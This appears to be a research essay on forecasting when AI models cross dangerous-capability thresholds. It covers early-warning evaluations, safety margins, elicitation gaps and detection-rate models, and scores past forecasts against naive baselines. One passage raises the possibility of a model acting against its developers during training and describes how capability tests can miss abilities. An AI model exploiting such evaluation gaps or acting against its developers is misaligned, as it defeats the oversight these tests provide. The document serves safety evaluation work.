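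*Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) defines the expected cost of delayed action as the value of the best action now minus the value of the best action later. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model will cross the threshold in six months, safeguards take six months to build, and each month without them after the crossing causes a loss of 3. Starting two months late then has an expected cost of 0.3 × 2 × 3 = 1.8, which is more than the cost of preparing. This calculation holds the probability fixed, but two more months might bring test results that make the preparation unnecessary, so the true cost of waiting could be lower.

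Lead time is also easy to inflate. *PaSBench-Video* (2026) tested whether AI models could warn in time about developing hazards in 481 videos. For most models, the median valid first warning came 1.1 to 1.6 seconds before it was too late. For two of the most sensitive models, it came more than three seconds before, probably because they warned so often that some warnings happened to come early. More sensitive models gave more warnings but not more correct ones. Anyone who reports a forecaster's lead time should therefore also report how many months of unnecessary preparation the warnings would have caused.

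### Early-warning tests and safety margins

A developer can also try to do without a date by setting an alert level below the capability threshold, testing its models regularly, and starting to prepare when one reaches the alert level. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced "early warning evaluations" for this purpose and planned to run them often enough to have notice before a model reached a threshold. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, if a model reached the alert level before the safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would pause deployment or development, or add other protections such as more precise tests.

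Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of the same policy, describes the alert as a sign that a model may reach the capability threshold before the next full assessment. Google then examines how close the model is and draws up a response plan. If the model still seems far from the threshold and its risks remain acceptable, the plan may include updating the alert level. Google may also wait until a model reaches the threshold to choose specific safeguards, because it can't always predict which ones will be appropriate. Waiting is understandable, but it uses up some of the time the alert was meant to provide.

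The safety margin is the distance between the alert and the threshold. Under the Code of Practice, it must allow for later improvements in the model, for tests that fail to bring out the model's full abilities, and for the historical accuracy of similar assessments. The last requirement gives companies a reason to track how accurate their past judgements were.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) applies the same idea to a government-led project. It recommends that the project require developers to report a capability at a level below the one where its risks become unacceptable, and that it set these reporting levels very conservatively until it has better ones.

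A safety margin still contains a forecast. To be safe, it has to cover the progress that models make between tests and while the developer builds safeguards:

margin = rate of progress × (time between tests + time to prepare).

With tests every three months, six months to prepare and growth of 15.5 index points a year, the margin should be about 11.6 points. If growth then rises to 28.8 points a year, models cover that distance in less than five months. In the worst case, a model passes the alert level just after a test and the developer notices three months later, leaving less than two months to build safeguards that take six. Google's policy allows for more frequent tests or a different alert level if progress speeds up, but this helps only if someone notices the change in time.

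### When warning signs do not come first

Early-warning tests also work only if there are warning signs to detect. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, argue that developers have little basis for assuming there will be. They start with the problem of elicitation, which is that a model may fail a test only because the tester didn't find the right method. In one test of exploiting a common kind of memory bug, GPT-4 Turbo succeeded 5% of the time. With better scaffolding, it succeeded 71% of the time on a single attempt and 100% with several.

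An early-warning system also depends on milder "precursor" abilities that exist, can be measured, and appear well before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can fail. The gap between the two abilities may be shorter than expected, so the dangerous one arrives before the next scheduled test, though more frequent tests would help. Or both abilities may arrive together, perhaps because a single advance in training or scaffolding caused both, and then no testing schedule gives any warning.

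How much this matters depends on the type of risk. If the risk is misuse, a developer who finds the ability after training can still withhold the model, provided nobody steals it. But finding the ability during training or internal use could already be too late if the model itself might act against its developers' wishes. Barnett and Thiergart therefore recommend conservative red lines that cover predictions about future models as well as tests of existing ones. When a test result crosses a red line, the developer should stop until it can make a principled case that continuing is safe.

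The argument shows that warning signs could fail, but not how often they do. In cybersecurity, OpenAI rated a model High about seven months before it rated one Critical, so the lower level did come first. But one case doesn't show that developers can rely on this order, and a developer who relies on it will have no safeguards ready if a model reaches the higher level first.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, turn the problem into a mathematical model. They make three main assumptions:

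- danger can be measured on a single scale, and tests can be ordered along it;
- each level of danger has a detection rate r, which is higher where testing is better;
- testers judge a model by the most dangerous ability they detect, and they never detect an ability that isn't there.

If r is constant, the probability of still having missed a crossing when a model is a distance d past the threshold is

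exp(−r × d).

In Bova and colleagues' illustration, danger runs from 0 to 10 and rises by one unit per time step, with the threshold at 5. They compare a strong set of tests with a weak one that detects danger at a quarter of the strong set's rate. They then repeat the comparison with testing that almost stops above level 6, as it might if evaluators ran out of money for harder tests. The chances of a miss given below come from the formula, using the detection rates that their results imply.

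| Detection rate | Chance of missing the crossing | Average lag if detected, in time steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 at every level | Below 0.01% | 0.5 |
| 0.5 at every level | 8% | 1.5 |
| 2, falling to 0.1 above level 6 | 9% | Just under 0.5 |
| 0.5, falling to 0.1 above level 6 | 41% | 1.27 |

The average lag for the weak tests improves from 1.5 to 1.27 steps when testing gets worse, because the lag counts only the crossings that testers detect, and many that they would have found late now go unnoticed. A lead time that leaves out missed crossings would be misleading in the same way.

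The miss rates also matter for the cost-loss rule. Suppose one release in eight crosses the threshold, L is 20, and the developer prepares only when the tests detect a crossing. If we ignore the cost of delays, relying on the weak tests with the gap costs about 1.09 per release, slightly more than always preparing, while relying on the strong tests with the same gap costs about 0.34.

Bova and colleagues also recommend that evaluators divide their budget between testing near the current level of danger and testing around the threshold. They find that testing only near the current level makes estimates fall further behind over time. Testing only around the threshold leaves evaluators unable to detect models approaching it, and a long run of negative results may persuade funders that the threshold is far away. They also warn that developers under competitive pressure may cut testing or dismiss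 early warnings as false positives.

These numbers are illustrative. Bova and colleagues considered fitting their model to published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, but found it hard to infer detection rates from the results. The model also leaves out the false positives that real tests produce, so it can show the danger of testing too little but not when a developer is being too cautious.

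### Disputed costs and constant warnings

Opponents of the decision standard object that nobody knows C or L. Suppose safeguards cost $100 million and the harm they are meant to prevent would cost $200 billion. L depends on how likely an unprotected crossing is to lead to that harm. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% puts L at $2 billion and prepares when the probability of a crossing exceeds 5%. Someone who thinks it is 0.01% puts L at $20 million, less than the safeguards cost, and never prepares. They could therefore disagree about which forecaster is better even if they agreed on every forecast.

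A developer and a regulator may also be counting different people's losses. The developer pays for most of the preparation, while the public would suffer most of the harm. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore have a much higher cost-loss ratio than a regulator, and could truthfully report that a forecast had no value to it.

Weather researchers deal with unknown costs by calculating a forecast's value for many cost-loss ratios. *GenCast* (2023), which introduced an AI weather model, does this for extreme weather, and *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) does it for ice on roads. Forecasts of threshold crossings could come with a table like the one above. If one forecast leads to lower costs at every plausible ratio, people don't have to agree on C and L to prefer it. If the ranking changes with the ratio, the table shows which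 assumption they disagree about.

Another objection is that if people blame forecasters only for missed crossings, forecasters will always predict one. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows how strong this incentive can be, using a simulation that compared the best possible forecasts with forecasts that were deliberately 2.5 units too high. Over all cases, the exaggerated forecasts had a mean squared error of 6.96, against 0.67 for the best ones. For the most extreme 5% of outcomes, the exaggerated forecasts had the lower error, at 1.61 against 2.12.

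Forecasters have this incentive outside simulations too. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison. The scientists were later acquitted, but a forecaster who watched that trial would have good reason to exaggerate the risk.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping cases by what the forecaster predicted instead of by what happened. If a forecaster gave each release in a group about a 30% chance of crossing a threshold, roughly three in ten should cross it. Someone who always predicts a crossing fails this check when there are enough cases.

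The full cost-loss calculation is less vulnerable to constant warnings because it adds a cost of 1 for every unnecessary preparation. But with a single threshold of 5%, forecasts of 6% and 99% lead to the same decision and the same cost, so a forecaster can exaggerate from one to the other without penalty. Averaging the costs over a range of cost-loss ratios, say from 1% to 20%, restores the incentive to be accurate within that range. Averaging evenly over every ratio from 0 to 1 gives the same ranking as the Brier score. Choosing between scoring accuracy and scoring decisions therefore partly means choosing how much weight to give low probabilities. For dangerous capabilities, low probabilities should get most of the weight, as long as the scorer fixes the range before seeing the outcomes.

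False alarms can waste preparation and make users trust later warnings less. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* adds a penalty for this loss of trust when false alarms are repeated. If a safety team predicts a threshold crossing before every release, managers may ignore the warning that turns out to be correct.

Forecasts judged by the decisions they inform still need a baseline. Richardson compares every forecast with the cheaper of always preparing and never preparing, and ECMWF, the European weather centre where he worked, advises users to follow that fixed strategy if a forecast does worse. In the invented record with L = 20, the cohort rule costs 25% less than always preparing, which is a fairer comparison than the 70% it saves over the modal rule. That 25% is 29% of what perfect foresight would save over always preparing.

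Always preparing may be an even harder baseline to beat for AI developers than for weather forecasters, because many safeguards last. A developer can reuse the same monitoring system for its next model, whereas a town has to grit its roads again every icy night. If one round of preparation covers five releases, the cost per release falls to 0.2 and the threshold for acting falls to 1%. Under the cohort rule, the developer would then prepare for every release, and a richer model would save money only if it correctly identified releases with less than a 1% chance of crossing the capability threshold.

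## How past forecasts of dangerous capabilities turned out

Most of the records scored so far were invented, because people have rarely put probabilities and deadlines on dangerous capabilities and then checked the results. A few such forecasts have now reached their deadlines. The closest to threshold forecasts come from a survey of predictions for 2025, in which respondents forecast whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it gave its models.

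### OpenAI's risk levels in 2025

AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran the survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. It drew 421 respondents, mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, describes the respondents as fairly junior. About three-quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. The group expected fast progress, and half thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

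At the time, OpenAI rated its models Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories. For each category, survey respondents estimated how likely OpenAI was to report a higher rating by the end of 2025 than o1-preview had received. The survey used the ratings OpenAI gave models before adding safeguards.

| Category | Level of o1-preview | Level asked about | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
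| Cybersecurity | Low | Medium or higher | 60% | Yes |
| CBRN weapons | Medium | High or higher | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low | Medium or higher | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium | High or higher | 40% | Unresolved, because OpenAI dropped the category |

The organisers reported different starting levels. Their May 2025 progress update, *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), put o1-preview at Low for CBRN and Medium for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* for o1-preview confirms the levels in the table, which Epoch AI also reported. The organisers probably swapped the two categories when writing up, since they would have had no reason to ask whether a model would reach Medium in cybersecurity if one already had. But a "no change" baseline depends on knowing the current level, and these two careful groups published different ones.

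Of the three questions that resolved, only the CBRN one concerned a serious threshold. OpenAI's rules still allowed it to release a model whose rating rose from Low to Medium. Respondents gave lower probabilities to the two rises to High, in CBRN and persuasion, than to the two rises to Medium.

### One score and several baselines

The Brier score of the three medians that resolved is

(0.4² + 0.7² + 0.35²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.258.

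A "no change" forecast gives each rise a probability of 0 and scores 1.0, the worst possible result. The survey medians have a skill score of 0.74 against that baseline. A forecast of 50% each time would have scored 0.25, slightly better than the medians' 0.26.

A third baseline uses only OpenAI's earlier scorecards. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024) rated the model Low in three categories and borderline Medium in persuasion. About a month later, OpenAI raised its CBRN rating to Medium for o1-preview, according to *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*. The finished o1, covered in OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (5 December 2024), apparently brought no further rise, since later documents give the first Medium ratings in autonomy and cybersecurity to o3-mini and deep research. If persuasion is counted as Medium throughout, ratings rose in one of eight opportunities (two new models in four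 categories), or 12.5%.

That figure is a rate per release, while the survey covered 13 months in which OpenAI was almost certain to release several models. The constant-hazard formula from the section on baselines converts it. OpenAI's scorecards covered four categories for about four months, which is 16 category-months with one rise, so the chance of a rise in a given category within 13 months is

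1 − exp(−13 ÷ 16) ≈ 56%.

| Baseline | Probability of each rise | Baseline's Brier score | Skill score of the survey medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 1.000 | 0.74 |
| Scorecard rate per release | 12.5% | 0.766 | 0.66 |
| Coin flip | 50% | 0.250 | −0.03 |
| Scorecard rate over 13 months | 56% | 0.197 | −0.31 |

The same forecasts therefore look excellent, mediocre or poor depending on the baseline. Because all three answers were yes, a rule that gives every question the same probability scores better than the medians if that probability is above 49% and worse if it is below.

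A strict judge would use the 56% rate, since anyone could have calculated it in December 2024 and Murphy advised using the most accurate naive method. However, the rate is based on a single event, and its 95% interval runs from 2% to 99%. It also depends on the date from which time is counted. If OpenAI had published a scorecard four months before GPT-4o's, with the same ratings, the rate would have been 33%, with a Brier score of 0.444, and the survey medians would have scored much better. Nobody seems to have named this baseline in advance, so choosing it involves some hindsight.

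### What three answers can show

If the true chances were 60%, 30% and 65%, forecasters who gave exactly those probabilities would have expected a Brier score of 0.226, not one near zero. The actual score of 0.258 is a little worse, which is unremarkable for three questions.

Comparing the probabilities each forecaster gave the outcomes also shows how little the outcomes reveal. If the three events were independent, the survey medians gave the combination of three rises a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.65 = 11.7%, compared with 12.5% for the coin flipper and about 17% for the scorecard rate. The first two figures are so close that an observer who began with no preference between the survey and the coin would still have almost none.

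The events weren't independent, which further weakens the evidence. OpenAI rated o3-mini Medium in autonomy and then, on 25 February 2025, rated deep research Medium in all four categories. Deep research ran on an early version of o3, which OpenAI had announced while the survey was open. One generation of models from one company settled two of the three questions about five weeks after the survey closed, so those answers reflect how well people understood o3 in January more than their ability to forecast a year ahead.

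### Whether the CBRN question resolved yes

In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to mark the CBRN question as ambiguous because OpenAI had just revised its framework to track biological and chemical capabilities instead of CBRN as a whole. By the time Epoch AI published the results, the answer was yes, because OpenAI had begun treating models as High in biology and chemistry that July.

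A High rating in biology would very likely have meant a High rating for CBRN under the old framework, so the narrower category is only a minor problem. The bigger problem is that OpenAI gave the rating as a precaution, without definitive evidence of the capability. "Yes" is still a reasonable answer to a question about what OpenAI would report, but the rating doesn't support Epoch AI's further conclusion that forecasters were wrong to doubt that models could give novices real help.

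The decision on the CBRN question also changes whether the survey's medians beat simple baselines. If the question is left out as ambiguous, the medians' Brier score falls to 0.141, which is 44% better than a coin flip and 28% better than the 56% scorecard rate. With the question included, the medians do worse than both.

Other forecasters also thought a High rating was less likely than not. Nine people answered the same question in Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024), and their combined forecast was 40%. According to Epoch AI, survey respondents who explained their answers often doubted that a model could devise truly novel threats. Under OpenAI's old definition, a model could be rated High either for that ability or for helping anyone with basic training create a CBRN threat. Some respondents apparently focused on the harder of these two criteria.

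People who answered in January also could not use OpenAI's deep research system card, which came out later. In it, OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats and said it expected them to cross the High threshold soon. A forecaster who could revise would surely have gone well above 30% then. Developers' safety teams can revise their forecasts at any time, so a survey with answers fixed in January probably understates how well those teams could forecast.

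### Benchmark forecasts from the same survey

The survey's respondents were much more accurate when forecasting test scores. Besides the three benchmarks described earlier, they forecast scores on OSWorld, which tests simple tasks on a computer, and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The last two columns show how far off each forecast was.

| Benchmark | Score given to respondents | Median forecast | Best score in 2025 | Forecast error | No-change error |
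|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 | 25.9 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 | 47 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 | 48.1 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 38.7 |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast missed by 10 percentage points on average and the no-change rule by 40. Some of the starting scores used for the no-change rule were out of date. OpenAI announced much higher results for o3 on two of the benchmarks while the survey was open, and the organisers had missed a 45% score on Cybench that the US government's AI safety institute measured for o1. Starting from those newer figures cuts the no-change error to 28 points, still nearly three times the median forecast's error.

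Trend lines are a harder test of the crowd's forecasts, and earlier data allow rough ones for two of the benchmarks. On OSWorld, the best score doubled from 12.2% in April 2024 to 24.5% at the time of the survey, about eight months later. Extending the trend from those two points by 13 months gives 44% with a straight line, 56% with an S-shaped curve, and 76% with steady doubling. The actual result was 72.6%, so the crowd's forecast of 60% was closer than the straight line and the S-shaped curve, but not as close as steady doubling. On RE-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 0.39 to 0.61 between its June and October 2024 versions, and a straight line through those scores reaches about 1.4 by the end of 2025. The final score was 1.13, much closer to the crowd's forecast of 1.1.

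Each trend had only two data points, so a forecaster could have justified almost any number, and the crowd may have done well mainly by picking sensible ones. The outcomes have problems too, because OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025 and the final RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven tasks.

The near-perfect FrontierMath median was partly luck. Respondents who answered before OpenAI announced o3 had a median about 30 points too low, those who answered afterwards had one about 10 points too high, and pooling the two groups gave 40%. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 ranked forecasters who answered before the announcement and 275 who answered after it. A different mix would have moved the pooled median, even if the forecasters had known no more or less about mathematics.

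Cybench was the worst miss, and also the benchmark closest to a dangerous capability. Some respondents did not extrapolate the existing trend. Many also thought that developers would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny. The outdated starting score probably contributed too. Respondents expected a gain of 27 points, and adding that to o1's 45% would have given 72% and halved the error. The miss was not unique to human judgement, since Pimpale and colleagues' statistical forecast of 66% by January 2026 was too low by almost as much as the respondents' forecast.

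Ajeya Cotra, who placed third in the survey, notes on her blog Planned Obsolescence that Claude Opus 4.5's 82% score on Cybench comes from solving 32 of the 39 tasks Anthropic ran. The survey question specified all 40 tasks, so the score would be 80% if the missing task counts as a failure. The difference doesn't matter here, but it could decide a yes-or-no question with a threshold of 81%.

Few people forecast every benchmark well. Three of the AI Futures Project's staff did especially well on Cybench, where progress was faster than the crowd expected. Two of them made their worst forecasts on RE-Bench and the third on SWE-bench Verified, in each case by predicting too much progress. Cotra also predicted too much progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. Someone who expects fast progress on every benchmark will be right about the ones where progress is fastest, so a good forecast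 on one benchmark is weak evidence of insight into that benchmark.

Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained the result. The share was 70% on Cybench and 87% on SWE-bench Verified. The ranges appear well calibrated, but all 130 ranges for Cybench were tested against the same result, so the survey provides five tests of calibration rather than several hundred.

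Assuming no change was more accurate than the median forecast on the survey's question about what share of Americans would name computers and technology as the country's most important problem. The share was about 0.45% at the start, the median forecast was 2%, and the outcome was 0.625%. The respondents expected both AI and public concern about it to grow quickly, but only AI did. A no-change baseline can be the best available forecast for something that changes slowly, even though it is very inaccurate for benchmark scores.

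### A longer test that began in 2022

The AI Digest survey looked about a year ahead and drew people who expected fast progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament looked further ahead and drew a more sceptical group. Its 169 participants were a mix of subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved.

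Four of them concerned AI: the best scores on three benchmarks and the date of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
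| QuALITY, reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold medal | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected much less progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. On the Olympiad question, scored as a yes-or-no event, neither group did much better than a flat "no", which requires no knowledge of AI. The flat "no" gets a Brier score of 1.0, the superforecasters 0.95 and the experts 0.84.

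Across all 38 questions, individual participants did not beat either a no-change forecast or a forecast that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change forecast, but no evidence that they beat the trend forecast.

This tournament is the largest direct comparison between forecasters and naive rules in this area, and supporters of baselines can reasonably cite it. However, the headline result is weaker evidence about AI than it appears. The Institute explains that the naive rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly. On the AI questions, forecasting no change would have done very badly. The tournament does support including a trend in the baseline, since the trend rule was never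 clearly beaten.

Expecting faster technological change in every field would have improved the same participants' AI forecasts but worsened their climate technology forecasts, which were already far too optimistic. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

### Biology tests and work in the laboratory

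The Forecasting Research Institute focused its next study on biological weapons. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments. Most expected this to happen after 2030. OpenAI's o3 matched the team in April 2025, within months of the survey, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

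An error of more than five years is very large for a forecast made so shortly before the event. Part of the reason may be that nobody had measured how close AI was to the threshold. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the paper about the study, describes a separate baselining study that the researchers ran after seeing the forecasts. It found that AI had already passed the threshold, so respondents were guessing at the current state of AI as well as its future. A forecast that assumed no change would also have been wrong, and there was no earlier series of team comparisons to extrapolate from.

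The experts' median estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the virology test. Those estimates are almost impossible to score, even after a decade, because the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% at an annual risk of 0.3% and still 86% at 1.5%. The forecast about the virology test, by contrast, could be checked within months.

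In a later study, forecasters erred in the other direction. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran an eight-week trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Some of them could use AI models from mid-2025, a few with their biological safeguards removed, and the others had only the internet. Before the results came out, 77 forecasters predicted how many novices in each group would complete all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, report these medians:

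| Group of forecasters | Success with internet only | Success with AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The natural baseline is to assume that AI makes no difference. The forecasters expected 12% for the internet group, so this baseline gives 12% for the AI group too, which is 7 points above the actual 5%. The median forecast of 27% was 22 points too high. The superforecasters came closest, although they had been the worst group on the AI questions in the 2022 tournament. They may just be slower than specialists to believe in large effects, which makes their forecasts more accurate when the effect is small.

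The trial was too small to show that AI didn't help. About five of 76 people succeeded in one group and four of 77 in the other, so a couple more successes in the second group would have reversed the order. The models it tested are also now more than a year old. The respondents who saw the results lowered their forecast for a repeat of the trial in 2026 to a 7% success rate with AI, rising to 11% in 2030. If those forecasts prove as wrong as the ones about the virology test, the respondents will have been wrong to lower their expectations because of the trial.

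The biology forecasts erred in different directions across the three targets from the opening section. In 2025, people underestimated how soon a model would match experts on a written test, and they gave a 30% chance to a determination that OpenAI then made. But they overestimated how much models would help novices with physical work, so they did not generally expect too little from AI in biology. A forecaster who responded to the first two errors by raising every estimate would have done even worse on the third.

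In the post *AI and Biological Risk*, one forecaster's median dates were late 2025 for AI being able to help novices acquire and use biological weapons, and late 2026 for AI being able to help experts develop novel ones. Developers made precautionary determinations a few months before the first date, but the Active Site trial found no sign of hands-on help at about the same time. Depending on which evidence counts, the first forecast was slightly late, about right or too early. For the second date, the best available evidence is Anthropic's judgement that its Mythos models had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons.

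### Forecasts for 2026 so far

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated their survey for 2026, with questions about benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. The survey closed on 25 January, and most of its questions resolve at the end of the year. In the meantime, some forecasters have been checking their own predictions.

In January, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, up from 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's older growth rate of 3.3-fold a year implied 16 hours, and its revised rate of about tenfold a year implied 48. By early March, as she writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, her forecast seemed clearly too conservative. The faster rate looks like the better forecast, but METR may be unable to confirm it. In May, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours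 or more and called measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its current tasks. Cotra had noted in January that measuring even 24 hours would require new tasks.

She forecast that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would reach 169 by the end of the year. The top score was 154 when she made the forecast and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so a straight line gives 169.5. Her forecast is so close to this that the outcome can't show whether she has any skill beyond extending the trend.

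Cotra also listed five tasks that she thought AI would not manage in 2026, with about 80% confidence in each. One was writing a paper from scratch that a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish. By the summer she thought this prediction had clearly failed, but when she checked, the case was more ambiguous than she had assumed. A company and a regulator with different interests would have much more trouble resolving such a question than the person who wrote it.

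Her forecast closest to a capability threshold is a 10% chance of near-full automation of AI research, which she defines as the leading company being able to dismiss its entire technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress. The definition is specific, but no company is going to dismiss its technical staff to test it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* offers a clearer way to compare judgement with trend extrapolation. It reports forecasts of METR's stricter measure, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. That length was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. Those forecasts imply a doubling about every seven months, close to METR's original trend for the 50% measure.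 At the revised rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the length would reach about 7.5 hours.

The same survey asked when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert answered 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. Even at one doubling every seven months, a model would reach eight hours around September 2027, so both groups expected progress to slow. They may have good reasons not to extrapolate the trend, which is the simplest forecasting rule, and it should be possible to check their forecasts within a few years.

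## How much richer models improve when data are few and unlike

A brief search found no published study that scores forecasts of capability thresholds against a modal or cohort baseline. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* comes closest, with a worked example of checking whether Claude Mythos Preview improved faster than the trend. Mythos scored about 161 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index in April 2026, 16 points above Claude Opus 4.5, released four and a half months earlier. At the earlier growth rate of 15.5 points a year, the gain would have been less than six points. But the example contains no forecast to score, and the three survey questions about OpenAI's risk levels are too few to settle much. The best available evidence is indirect and comes from other fields, where researchers have properly compared richer forecasts with simple rules.

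### Many variables, small gains

The Fragile Families Challenge is the closest test of how much extra information helps. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) gave 160 teams data on 4,242 families who had a child in a large US city around 2000. The data included 12,942 variables about each family, collected between the child's birth and age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers showed them the outcomes for half of the families and scored their predictions on families whose outcomes they had not seen.

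The organisers used a skill score that compares each prediction with predicting the average for every family. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The organisers also built a regression with only four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the outcome (or something close to it) at age nine. The best entries were only slightly better than this regression, and many other entries were worse.

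Three of the outcomes were yes-or-no events, which the organisers scored with the Brier skill score, as *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* notes. About 23% of the main caregivers in the training data had taken part in job training, coincidentally the same as the crossing rate among rated AI releases. At that rate, a skill score of 0.05 means lowering the Brier score from 0.177 to 0.168. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) rescored the job-training forecasts for 1,103 families and found that no team predicted better than nine benchmark forecasts the organisers had made with common statistical and machine-learning methods.

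The task was also easier than real forecasting, because the teams had age-15 outcomes for half of the families and could learn directly how those outcomes related to the earlier data. Someone forecasting next year's threshold determinations has none of that year's outcomes to learn from.

Richer models also improved predictions little across a much larger set of outcomes, so the result probably doesn't depend on the organisers having picked six unusually unpredictable ones. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same study to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The winning method improved the skill score by a median of 0.01 over a regression on a single variable, and did worse than that regression for 31% of the outcomes. Even among the most predictable tenth of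 outcomes, the median improvement was only 0.06.

The child's height was an exception, with an improvement of about 0.3, but that baseline used only the child's sex. When Cantrell and colleagues added height percentile at age nine, the simple regression nearly matched the winning method. The winning method had looked much better because the baseline left out an obvious variable. For capability thresholds, the obvious variable is probably how close the developer's latest model came to the threshold.

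To find out why predictions were so poor, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They divide the expected squared error into two parts:

expected error = irreducible error + learning error.

Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among people who look identical in the data. For example, one girl's grades fell because her father died after the last data collection. One boy did badly in the only term that counted because he was attending online school from the basement, where he played video games. Learning error comes from misestimating the average outcome for people who look identical, and it grows when there are many variables and few people. Adding variables can therefore reduce irreducible error but increase learning error.

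Threshold forecasts have little data to draw on, and the cases may not be alike. There are only five crossings to learn from, and a company may shelve a model or rewrite a threshold after the forecast is made.

*A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) covered 71 studies that predicted yes-or-no clinical outcomes with both machine learning and logistic regression. Both methods are richer than a simple rate, so the review can't show whether either beats one. It does suggest that extra complexity is hard to exploit even with far more data than threshold forecasters have. The median study had a sample of 1,250 and eight events for each predictor it considered. At that ratio, five threshold crossings would be too few to support even one predictor.

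### Where richer forecasts won

Richer models did much better at forecasting deaths from COVID-19. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts every week from universities, companies and government teams, so nobody could adjust them after seeing the outcomes. Its baseline assumed that weekly deaths would stay at the latest figure, with a margin of uncertainty based on past changes. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models over 79 weeks, including the baseline and an ensemble that combined the teams' forecasts. Eighteen beat the baseline. The ensemble was the most accurate, with 39% less error than the baseline, while the worst model had more than three times the baseline's error.

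The advantage of richer models grew with the forecast period. One week ahead, 11 models beat the baseline, and four weeks ahead, 19 did. This is encouraging for threshold forecasts, which usually look months ahead, because the baseline's assumption of no change becomes less accurate over time. But the forecasts also got worse, with about 76% more error at four weeks than at one.

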